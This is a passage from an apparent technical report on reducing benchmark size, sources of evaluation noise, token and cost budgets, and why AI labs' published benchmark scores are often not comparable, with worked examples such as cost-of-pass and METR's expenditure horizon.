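### A small benchmark of long documents

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) reduced LongBench from nearly 5,000 questions to 237 in *MiniLongBench*, which lowered the cost of a run to 4.5% of the original. They first converted each text into ten numbers that roughly represent its content. They then used item response theory and the results of 20 models to adjust these numbers so that they also reflected which models succeeded. Finally, they grouped the questions into 237 clusters and kept one question from each.

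MiniLongBench has fewer questions than LongBench, but its documents are just as long. It has six questions about stories instead of 200, and those stories average 22,967 words, compared with 18,409 in LongBench. The test therefore still measures how models read long texts, although the texts must be shortened for a model with a small context window.

Across more than 60 models, scores on the 237 questions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with full LongBench scores, which rose to 0.97 when Huang and colleagues used the answers to predict the full score. But the models range from an early Llama with a 2,000-token window to DeepSeek-V3, and such different models are easy to rank. The small set also can't replace LongBench's results for single tasks. The passage-counting task has only four questions left, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 25 points.

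Some of the same researchers have since found that choosing questions carefully is little better than sampling them at random. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several methods on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the questions on the 44 text benchmarks, estimates from random sampling were off from the full score by 3.2 points on average, and those from the tinyBenchmarks method by 3.3. But random sampling occasionally produces a large error. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average this out. The shared error matters less for ranking models tested on the same sample.

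The paper's method, BestRand, is designed to avoid unrepresentative samples. It runs five models on a pool of questions four times as large as needed, draws 128 random sets from the pool and keeps the one whose average scores are closest to the pool's. When the evaluator keeps 20% of the questions, this lowers the average error on text benchmarks from 2.1 to 1.7 points. Increasing a random sample from 20% to 27% of the questions would lower the error by about the same amount.

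### Sets chosen on older models

Methods that learn from earlier models assume that new models will succeed and fail in similar patterns. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this assumption for 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one condition, they divided the models at random into old and new. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for some methods.

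| Method | Questions | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Combined method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 50 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random sample corrected with predictions | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was the most accurate method for similar models but among the worst for stronger ones. It was fitted to the relationship between small-set scores and full scores among weak models, which didn't hold for better ones. Only the last method in the table still beat a random sample of the same size, because it uses predictions just to adjust the sample's average.

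Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even when the new models resemble the old ones. Their averages support this for stronger models, but for similar models the regression with 50 questions had a lower average error (2.7) than a random sample of 100 (3.3).

Ling and colleagues found a smaller problem when they chose questions using older models and tested newer ones. The average error was 2.3 points for the tinyBenchmarks method, 2.0 for random sampling and 1.7 for BestRand. Both studies found that methods fitted to past results lose their advantage over random sampling on new models. How much they lose seems to depend on the method and on how much the new models differ from the older ones. Scores are hardest to estimate for a model that sets a new record, and those scores attract the most attention.

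### Why agent tests shrink less

A hundredfold reduction is impossible for most agent benchmarks because they are too small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a hundredth of it would be less than one task. Results on one task are also a poor predictor of results on another. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight agent benchmarks and found average correlations between tasks of only 0.03 to 0.30, so there are few groups of tasks that a single task could represent. The scaffold affects results too, so a reduced set has to work for new scaffolds as well as new models.

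Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help to rank them. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the amount the result reveals about the agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. Filtering seven benchmarks this way removed 44% to 70% of their tasks, making them 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Ndzomga estimates the savings in money by assuming that all tasks cost the same, but agents may well spend more on the hardest ones, and dropping those would then save more.

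The reduced sets largely preserved agents' rankings. When Ndzomga used earlier agents to predict the results of later ones, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.95 across Terminal-Bench and the six other benchmarks. Random sets of the same size did equally well on Terminal-Bench, but on Online Mind2Web the worst one reached only 0.54. Predicted scores were much less reliable than predicted rankings, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the reduced sets to make claims about how capable an agent is.

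The rule also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark before it saves anything, and it fails if few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only four of 65 tasks qualified. If models improve suddenly, the chosen tasks can become too easy, and the evaluator then has to run the full benchmark again.

The rule doesn't suit institutes that test for dangerous abilities, because it removes tasks that no earlier agent has solved, and these institutes want to detect when a new agent first solves one.

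*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes keeping every task but stopping each attempt early and predicting how it would have ended, partly from the records of other agents. This could save money on long attempts, but predictions based on past agents may again be wrong for an agent that works differently.

### Repeats and consistent success

The error in a score has two sources: which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and which answers the model happens to give. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

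**(variance between questions + variance between answers / *K*) / *n***

Repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question lower the variance by a third, four lower it by half, and no number of repeats can lower it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance with the same total number of answers as asking each original question twice. An evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore add new questions first and repeat questions only when there are no new ones left. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 12.9 to 6.8 points, after correcting the slip mentioned above.

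Some evaluators try to avoid repeats by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Miller advises against this because it can change the average score and doesn't necessarily make the test more precise. In one example, a temperature of zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, because agents with the same score on a single run can differ in how reliably they solve each task. For example, two agents might both score 60% on a single run, where one always solves the same 60% of tasks and the other has a 60% chance on every task. Over eight runs, the first agent solves 60% of the tasks every time. The second solves nearly all of them at least once, but only 1.7% (0.6⁸) in all eight runs.

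Real agents are somewhere in between. On τ-bench, a customer service test, Hugging Face cites a success rate of 60% on a single run, but only 25% when a task must be solved in all eight runs. An evaluator can't get the second figure from one run of a larger benchmark, but can afford to estimate it by running a random sample of tasks eight times. Eight runs of 50 tasks take 400 attempts, compared with 2,400 for all 300 tasks in Online Mind2Web.

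Reporting only the best of several runs creates a different error. If ten equally good models each answer 50 different questions and score around 50%, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average, by luck. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for this effect when it estimates the best performance available at each cost.

### Noise and bias

Dropping questions at random adds noise, so a score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the noise shrinks as the sample grows. Asking more questions doesn't remove the bias from truncation, which shifts scores in one direction.

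In the earlier example of 500 questions about documents of 200,000 tokens, the input for a full run costs $500. A budget of $80 pays for 80 questions with complete documents, or for all 500 with documents cut to 32,000 tokens. Suppose the model would score 90% on the full test and 25% by guessing. Suppose also that each question depends on one passage, and that these passages are spread evenly through the documents.

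| Way of spending $80 | Expected score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 random questions, full documents | 90% | ±6.6 |
| 500 questions, documents cut to 16% | 35% | ±4.2 |

The truncated test has the smaller margin of error, but its score is about 55 points too low. Adding questions would narrow the margin without correcting the score. If all the evidence were at the start of the documents, truncation would be the better choice, with an expected score of 90% and a margin of ±2.6 points. To choose between the two tests, the evaluator has to know where the evidence is, and nobody has marked it in most real documents.

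When *k* questions are drawn at random from a benchmark of *N*, sampling noise typically shifts the score from its full-benchmark value by an amount proportional to √((*N* − *k*)/*k*). Ling and colleagues measured an average error of 2.11 points on text benchmarks when using 20% of the questions. Scaling that error by the formula gives about 3.17 points with 10% of the questions and 1.06 with 50%, and the measured errors were 3.17 and 1.05.

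This applies only to random samples. A set of questions chosen for difficulty or for fit to older models can be biased too, as the 12.8-point error in the study by Zhang and colleagues shows. Random sampling can also miss rare abilities. If a model can solve only two of 100 dangerous tasks, a random half of the test misses both about a quarter of the time.

Some tests are too short to cut questions from. AISI's The Last Ones is a single task, so an evaluator can make it cheaper only by running fewer attempts or lowering the cap. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which is compatible with a rate from 26% to 88%. Ten attempts were enough to show that the model could carry out the attack, but not that the newer version was better at it.

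## Why published scores from different laboratories often cannot be compared

In September 2026, OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra listed scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The second figure is Anthropic's own result and also appears in its *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model. The two scores are in the same row, but the companies disclose very different amounts about how they got them.

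| Setting | Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%) | GPT-6 Astra (57.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, restricted page fetching, code execution | Not specified |
| Total budget | 1 million tokens | Not stated |
| Output cap per response | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compaction | None | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Whichever scored highest |
| Attempts | Average of five | Not stated |
| Questions | 2,500 | Not stated |
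| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated |

Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had a second model review every transcript, and marked answers wrong if Fable 5.1 had taken them from such a site. Astra's test was easier if OpenAI took no such precautions but harder if OpenAI allowed fewer tokens, so the 7.8-point gap could overstate or understate the difference between the models.

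### What published sources disclose

To find out what budgets are typical, McFadyen and colleagues collected the settings reported in 61 benchmark papers, developers' release documents and well-known leaderboards covering their seven benchmarks. Of these sources, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit, 93% no limit on turns and 93% no limit on cost. Fifty-six percent didn't state how many times the model attempted each task. Readers can't tell whether a test had no limits or had limits that weren't reported.

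The survey's table includes 18 entries with information on token limits. Eight come from Epoch AI, three from AISI and four from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Only three come from a developer's model release. The table below shows those three and some of the others.

| Model | Benchmark | Limits and attempts disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 million tokens per task, standard time limits |
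| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | SWE-Bench Pro | One attempt, one submission |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | SWE-Bench Pro | 32,000 output tokens |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (Alibaba) | SWE-Bench Pro | None |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | SWE-Bench Pro | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Humanity's Last Exam | 96,000 reasoning tokens, 48,000 per step, 120 turns, eight attempts |

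Disclosure varies within companies as well as between them. Moonshot's disclosure for Kimi K2 Thinking was the most detailed in the survey for Humanity's Last Exam, but the company gave no limits for Kimi K2.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. The survey includes no Meta models.

The percentages probably exaggerate how much developers withhold. The survey counts each document separately, so a short launch post is counted as omitting the setting even if a longer system card gives it. But many readers see only the launch post, and companies copy rivals' scores into their own tables without the settings.

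Where sources do give limits, they often use different units, such as minutes or turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the token ranges mentioned earlier, roughly 1 million to 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by counting the tokens that agents in their own runs had used by the point where the limit would have stopped them. They averaged the counts for each model and took the median across models. The estimates are rough because a model that generates text faster uses more tokens in the same time. The paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro also capped each attempt at $2, a limit that none of the survey's other sources on that benchmark mentions.

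Epoch AI raised its token budget for FrontierMath during 2025. It allowed 100,000 tokens per attempt when it tested o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 4 between March and July, and 1 million by November, when it tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4's July score and Gemini 3 Pro's November score were therefore obtained with budgets that differed tenfold. In the AISI experiment, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, so Epoch AI's increase could easily have mattered too.

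### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench scores can differ because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1, according to R&D World (2026), but 42.0% in Anthropic's test on version 4.0, which has different and harder tasks. Anthropic describes earlier versions as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. Version 4.0 allows more time and, on a few tasks, more memory and processing power.

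The companies' September documents both report results for version 4.0. The last column gives the public leaderboard's scores, as Anthropic quotes them.

| Model | OpenAI's page | Anthropic's card | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 60.9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
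| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |

OpenAI's row evidently combines figures from different sources. The figure for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's internal test, the figure for Fable 5 matches the leaderboard, and the figure for Opus 5 matches neither. Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code at maximum effort, with 10 to 15 attempts per task, and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. OpenAI does not report a scaffold, number of attempts or token limit for Astra.

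Astra's lead of 2.1 points over Fable 5.1 is therefore too small to mean much, even if the unstated settings were identical. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 3.0 points higher than Astra. So whether OpenAI or Anthropic appears to lead depends on which version of Anthropic's model the table includes.

On a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, the ranking of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which of two valid measurements of Fable 5 is used. Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 22.4%, but OpenAI's page uses the leaderboard's score for Fable 5, which is only 21.4%. The standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, so neither order is reliable.

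### BrowseComp and MRCR

BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI's page lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5, but doesn't state the scaffold, the token limit or whether a single agent did the searching. The number of agents can change the ranking. R&D World lists two results for Claude Mythos 5, 88.0% for one agent and 93.3% for several working together, which would place it fourth and first, respectively, on OpenAI's list. A team of agents usually reads and writes far more than a single agent, so the two results probably also reflect very different budgets.

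The only test in the long-context section of Anthropic's September card is ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. The card has no section on BrowseComp or on MRCR, in which a model must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation. Both companies make claims about long inputs, but they base them on different tests.

OpenAI reports MRCR with eight similar requests hidden in each conversation, and gives separate scores for two length ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3%. If a table lists a single "MRCR" score without the range, Sol's result could therefore differ by almost 18 points depending on which range was used. OpenAI gives no scores for Claude or Gemini models.

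OpenAI's page doesn't specify which tokenizer defines the ranges. If another company's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text, a conversation of 800,000 tokens becomes 1.04 million and no longer fits into a window of a million. That company would have to shorten the conversation, skip it or sort it into a different range. Astra itself accepts at most 922,000 input tokens through OpenAI's API, so if the ranges are measured with its own tokenizer, it couldn't read the longest conversations that the upper range allows. Perhaps the test has no conversations that long, or OpenAI ran it in its research environment under a higher limit.

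### Which model answered

Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and a different Claude model can take over when this happens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 sometimes fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. R&D World gives this as the reason Fable 5 scored 84.3% while Mythos 5 scored 88.0%.

Testers handle these cases differently. The entry in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* is labelled "Default Fallback", so its score of 65 is for a combination of models. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, excludes nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable 5.2's score on that leaderboard therefore covers only part of the test.

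OpenAI's September page puts scores obtained by different methods in the same columns. For a medical test, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. The Fable scores for two other tests come from Mythos, and three life science tests have no Fable scores because the models refused most of the questions. OpenAI explains this in footnotes, but these are easily lost when someone copies the numbers elsewhere.

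Counting the fallback model's answers makes sense for customers, because those are the answers they would get. An institute that wants to know what the underlying model can do needs the Mythos score. Excluding the affected tasks serves neither purpose well, unless the tester excludes them for every model.

### When two testers get different scores

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a computer. Anthropic reports a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5, while OpenAI's page lists 70.2% for the same model, a result that the benchmark's own researchers obtained. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so Opus 5 is either 2.8 points ahead or 2.4 points behind, depending on which score is used.

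According to OpenAI's footnotes, the lower score, 70.2%, comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and uses the official tasks and grading. Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Because the selection of tasks also differs, the published scores aren't enough to determine how much each of the three differences contributed to the 5.2-point gap. Astra's score also comes from the offline subset, so 70.2% is the better figure to compare with it.

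The scoring rule affects results more than the choice of tester does. Both of these OSWorld scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks. When Anthropic counted only fully completed tasks, Opus 5 scored 39.6%.

OpenAI also retested three Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks, and got lower scores than Anthropic for all of them.

| Model | Anthropic's result | OpenAI's result | Difference |
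|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 3.4 |

All three scores fell by similar amounts and the models stayed in the same order, which suggests a difference in scoring, although OpenAI, as a rival, has an interest in a low result. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, adjusted scores for answer length and kept negative scores. A tester who sets negative scores to zero gets a higher average from the same answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 in OpenAI's test. Fable 5 is practically level with Astra if Anthropic's score for Fable 5 is used, but 2.5 points behind if OpenAI's is used.

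Changing the grader can have much larger effects. On DRACO, a test of long research reports, the original grading model is no longer available, so Anthropic graded with Claude Opus 4.6 instead. According to the benchmark's paper, the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. Anthropic therefore warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the paper. Its Claude scores can still be compared with one another, because the same model graded them all.

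Developers and outside testers can get similar scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's results and the public leaderboard's both came from running Claude models in Claude Code. They differed by 0.5 points for Opus 5 and 2.5 for Fable 5, which Anthropic considers within the noise. So a developer's score isn't necessarily inflated, and an outside tester who uses the same settings can confirm it.

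### The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 case

Unequal budgets can also make it hard to see progress between two models from the same company. GPT-5.5's first benchmark scores were only slightly better than GPT-5.4's, and some users doubted it was much of an improvement. Within hours of its release, developers who gave it harder tasks found it much better at long chains of reasoning and sustained work. besthub.dev's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI's Real Upper Limit?* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, uses this case to argue that benchmark scores hid much of the improvement.

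According to Brown, evaluators often choose the settings that give each model its highest score, so the models may use very different amounts of computation. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 disappeared in a comparison at "maximum test compute". GPT-5.4 probably caught up by using more tokens. If both models reached 70%, but GPT-5.4 needed 10 million tokens and GPT-5.5 only 3 million, a table of best scores would show no progress, while a comparison at 3 million tokens might show a large gap.

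The case is plausible but not well documented. Brown works for the company whose model had disappointed some users, and developers' impressions from the first few hours aren't measurements. McFadyen and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5, so their capability curves can't confirm or refute the case. A tie at the maximum is also a real finding, because it means that someone who can pay for enough tokens gets the same result from the older model. But it doesn't show how much cheaper the newer model may be.

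A limit can also make progress look larger than it was. OpenAI tested its models on 20 recent vulnerabilities in software used by the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%, but OpenAI notes that Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, and Astra's score is about 3.4 times that.

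### Showing each model at its best

Developers can defend these differences by arguing that each model should run at the settings that suit it. OpenAI's page gives the highest score at any effort level, and Anthropic normally uses maximum effort. Customers use Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If both companies' models had to use the same unfamiliar scaffold, the result might mainly show which model happened to suit it better. The HAL tests described earlier found that kind of mismatch between two web scaffolds.

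The coding benchmark FrontierCode shows why identical settings can be unfair. It counts any change to a file outside the task's scope as a failure. At high effort, Claude Fable 5.1 solved more of the actual problems but also made more small, unrequested changes, so its best score, 63.6%, came at medium effort. Requiring every model to run at maximum effort would have lowered its score.

But OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models different instructions on the same benchmark. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and Astra scored 64.5%. OpenAI says that this extra instruction resembles one it uses in Codex and that it didn't optimise the wording for the benchmark. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced unrequested changes by Fable 5.1, but reported the score without it. Astra's lead of 0.9 points over Fable 5.1 may therefore come from the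 instruction.

The effect of a developer's own scaffold can be just as hard to judge. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents play unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, with two settings changed to match real use more closely. The same row of results lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target this benchmark, but it gives no score for Astra without them, so readers can't tell how much they affected the result. The other two scores also come from runs at different effort levels. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 ran at high effort, which cost $20,700, and Sol at maximum effort, which cost $25,100.

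Choosing the best of several settings also favours lucky results, just as choosing the best of several runs does. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That bias is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

A best-setting score measures what a customer could get from a product with no limit on spending. That is useful to a company with a few very valuable tasks, but it doesn't show which model does more with the same resources, or how fast models are improving at a fixed cost. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. For most buyers, the cost difference matters more than the score difference, and a table of best scores omits it.

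### How to decide whether two scores are comparable

The checks below start with the quickest. If two scores fail the first check, the rest are usually unnecessary.

1. **Make sure it is the same test.** Compare the benchmark's version, the set of questions and the scoring rule, including whether unfinished work earns credit. For tests of long inputs, compare the length ranges and the tokenizer that defines them.
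2. **Find out which system produced each score.** Look for a fallback model, a version with fewer safeguards, several agents working together or extra instructions.
3. **Compare the limits.** Convert turns or minutes into tokens if possible, and check whether the scaffolds compact the history. If the limits differ, look for the share of attempts that reached them. A limit that hardly any attempts reached can't explain a large gap.
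4. **Check the grader and the number of attempts.** A different grading model can shift every score. An average of five attempts isn't comparable with the best of five.
5. **Compare the gap with the noise.** For two independent scores, a gap smaller than 2 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²) could easily be chance. If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison can detect smaller gaps.
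6. **Decide what the comparison is for.** Someone choosing a product can accept different scaffolds and effort levels if the costs are also available. Someone measuring progress between models needs the same budget for both.

When a laboratory doesn't report a setting, it is safest to assume that the setting differs from the one used elsewhere. Some comparisons can still support a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the two published scores for Claude Fable 5 are 21.4% and 24.7%. Small differences in grading or luck can't explain a gap of about 40 points, although a very tight limit on Fable 5 could. Anthropic ran Fable 5 at maximum effort in its own scaffold, so such a tight limit is unlikely, and Astra is almost certainly better at these tasks.

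On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra fail the first check because the tasks and grading differ. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 pass every check. Both models ran in Claude Code at maximum effort, with 15 attempts at each of the same 66 tasks. Opus 5 leads by 10.3 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5.7 points.

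## Reporting a score together with its budget

A score is much easier to interpret when the tester also reports the budget behind it. A July 2026 note by METR lists ways to do this. It describes an agent by its capability curve, a function *s*(*x*) that gives the score the agent reaches after spending *x* in money, tokens or time. Most published results reduce this curve to a single number.

### Ways to summarise a capability curve

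Testers usually choose a budget *x̄* and report the score *s*(*x̄*). This works well if the score levels off below that budget. If the score is still rising, it depends on the choice of *x̄*, and a different budget might reverse a ranking. Testers sometimes have a reason to keep the budget low. METR quotes AISI as explaining that it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, agents succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

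A tester can also raise the budget until the score plateaus, choosing a minimum slope *ε* and reporting *s*(*x*) at the first budget *x* where *s*′(*x*) < *ε*. In its work on time horizons, METR gave models enough tokens to reach a plateau. The method fails if the curve never flattens, and it gives too low a score if the curve flattens before rising again. The score also doesn't show the cost of reaching the plateau, which could be $1 or $500 for the same 70%.

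For some purposes it is better to fix a target score *s̄* and report *s*⁻¹(*s̄*), the smallest budget that reaches it. Gundlach and colleagues used this measure to estimate how quickly prices fall. It suits a buyer choosing among models that can all do the task. But the measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target, and it misses progress on tasks that older models couldn't solve at any price.

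If scores keep rising as the budget grows, the tester can report how fast. When each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points, that number is the slope. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the speed of a program, METR suggests reporting the elasticity, which is the percentage improvement from spending 1% more. The tester should report a score along with the slope, because a weak model may improve quickly only because it started low.

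The full curve contains all of these numbers. One long run per task can produce it, as on SceneActBench, if the agent doesn't know its budget. However, METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, because someone with a week for a job plans differently from someone with a day. METR adds that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

Agents that are told their budget have to be run separately at each budget, but if each budget is at least double the last, the smaller ones add up to less than the largest. Runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens use at most 15 million tokens in total, compared with 8 million for the longest run alone. If each budget is ten times the last, the smaller runs add only about 11%.

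### Two curves that cross

Suppose two models' scores, in percent, depend on the dollars spent per task as follows:

*s*_A(*x*) = 50 + 5 · log₁₀(*x*)

*s*_B(*x*) = 35 + 15 · log₁₀(*x*)

The curves cross at about $32, where both models score 57.5%.

| What the tester reports | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 per task | 55% | 50% |
| Score at $100 per task | 60% | 65% |
| Budget needed for 55% | $10 | $22 |
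| Budget needed for 60% | $100 | $46 |
| Gain per tenfold increase | 5 points | 15 points |

Model A scores higher than model B at $10 but lower at $100. Fixing the score instead of the budget doesn't produce a single winner either, because A is cheaper for any target below 57.5% and B is cheaper for any target above it. If one laboratory tests A at $10 and another tests B at $100, B appears to lead by 10 points, but it leads by only 5 when both are tested at $100.

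The plateau rule does no better here. Each time the budget doubles, model A gains 1.5 points and model B gains 4.5. If the tester stops when a doubling adds less than 2 points, A is at its plateau from the start, but B doesn't reach one until its score approaches 100% and the formula stops applying. The tester might then report A's score at $1 and B's at $1,000.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and success in one number. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, an agent needs 1/*R* attempts on average for one success, so

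**cost-of-pass = *C* / *R***

An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2.50. One that costs $1.50 and succeeds 75% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2.00, so it is cheaper per success, even though each attempt costs three times as much. If an agent never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a correct answer costs nothing. If checking each attempt by hand costs $1, the figures rise to $7.50 and $3.33, and the more reliable agent's advantage grows much larger. *C* and *R* also depend on the budget cap, so a cost-of-pass figure is incomplete without it.

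Dividing an agent's average cost per attempt by its average success rate can understate the cost of solving every task in a benchmark. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt, always solves one task and solves another 1% of the time. This calculation gives $1.98 per success. But the second task costs $100 per success on average, so solving both costs $101, or $50.50 per task.

If an agent never solves one of the tasks, the cost of a correct answer, averaged over all tasks, is infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by assigning each problem to a human expert whenever the expert would be cheaper. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B available and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. For adding two-digit numbers, o3-mini cost about 23 times as much as Llama. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices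 are out of date, but they show why the cheapest model per token may not be the cheapest per correct answer.

### The expenditure horizon

Cost-of-pass requires tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't. For open-ended work such as making a program faster, METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. If *s*_A is the agent's curve and *s*_H the human's,

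**expenditure horizon = the largest *x* at which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)**

Agents currently tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR suggests this is because agents find only certain kinds of improvement, and they find those quickly and then run out. This would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. It calculated that a 1% speedup takes a human about 16 hours, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds. They had 32 graphics processors and up to $10,000 each to spend over five days.

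METR then repeated the timings to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest horizon and achieved a speedup of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of that speedup. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

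The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says that the ranking is roughly preserved, but the comparison has only two models, and their order reverses in the first row. METR also expected the speedup at the crossing point to be fairly stable, but for Opus 4.8 it is 0.12% in the first row and 1.3% and 1.4% in the last two. The $14,400 figure exceeds the maximum spent on a run, so it presumably assumes that the agent would make no further progress. For these reasons, the curves are better evidence than the horizon.

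An agent saves no money at the horizon, because a human would achieve the same result for the same amount, so the horizon doesn't measure how much the agent saves. The saving comes at lower budgets. If an agent achieves a 1% speedup for $1,000 and a human would need $2,500, using the agent up to that point and then switching to the human saves $1,500.

The measure may not stay useful for long, because the curves never cross if an agent beats people at every budget. In that case, METR suggests in its note comparing how much the agent and people would each cost to reach the same score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the experiment also left out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

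### Tokens, money or time

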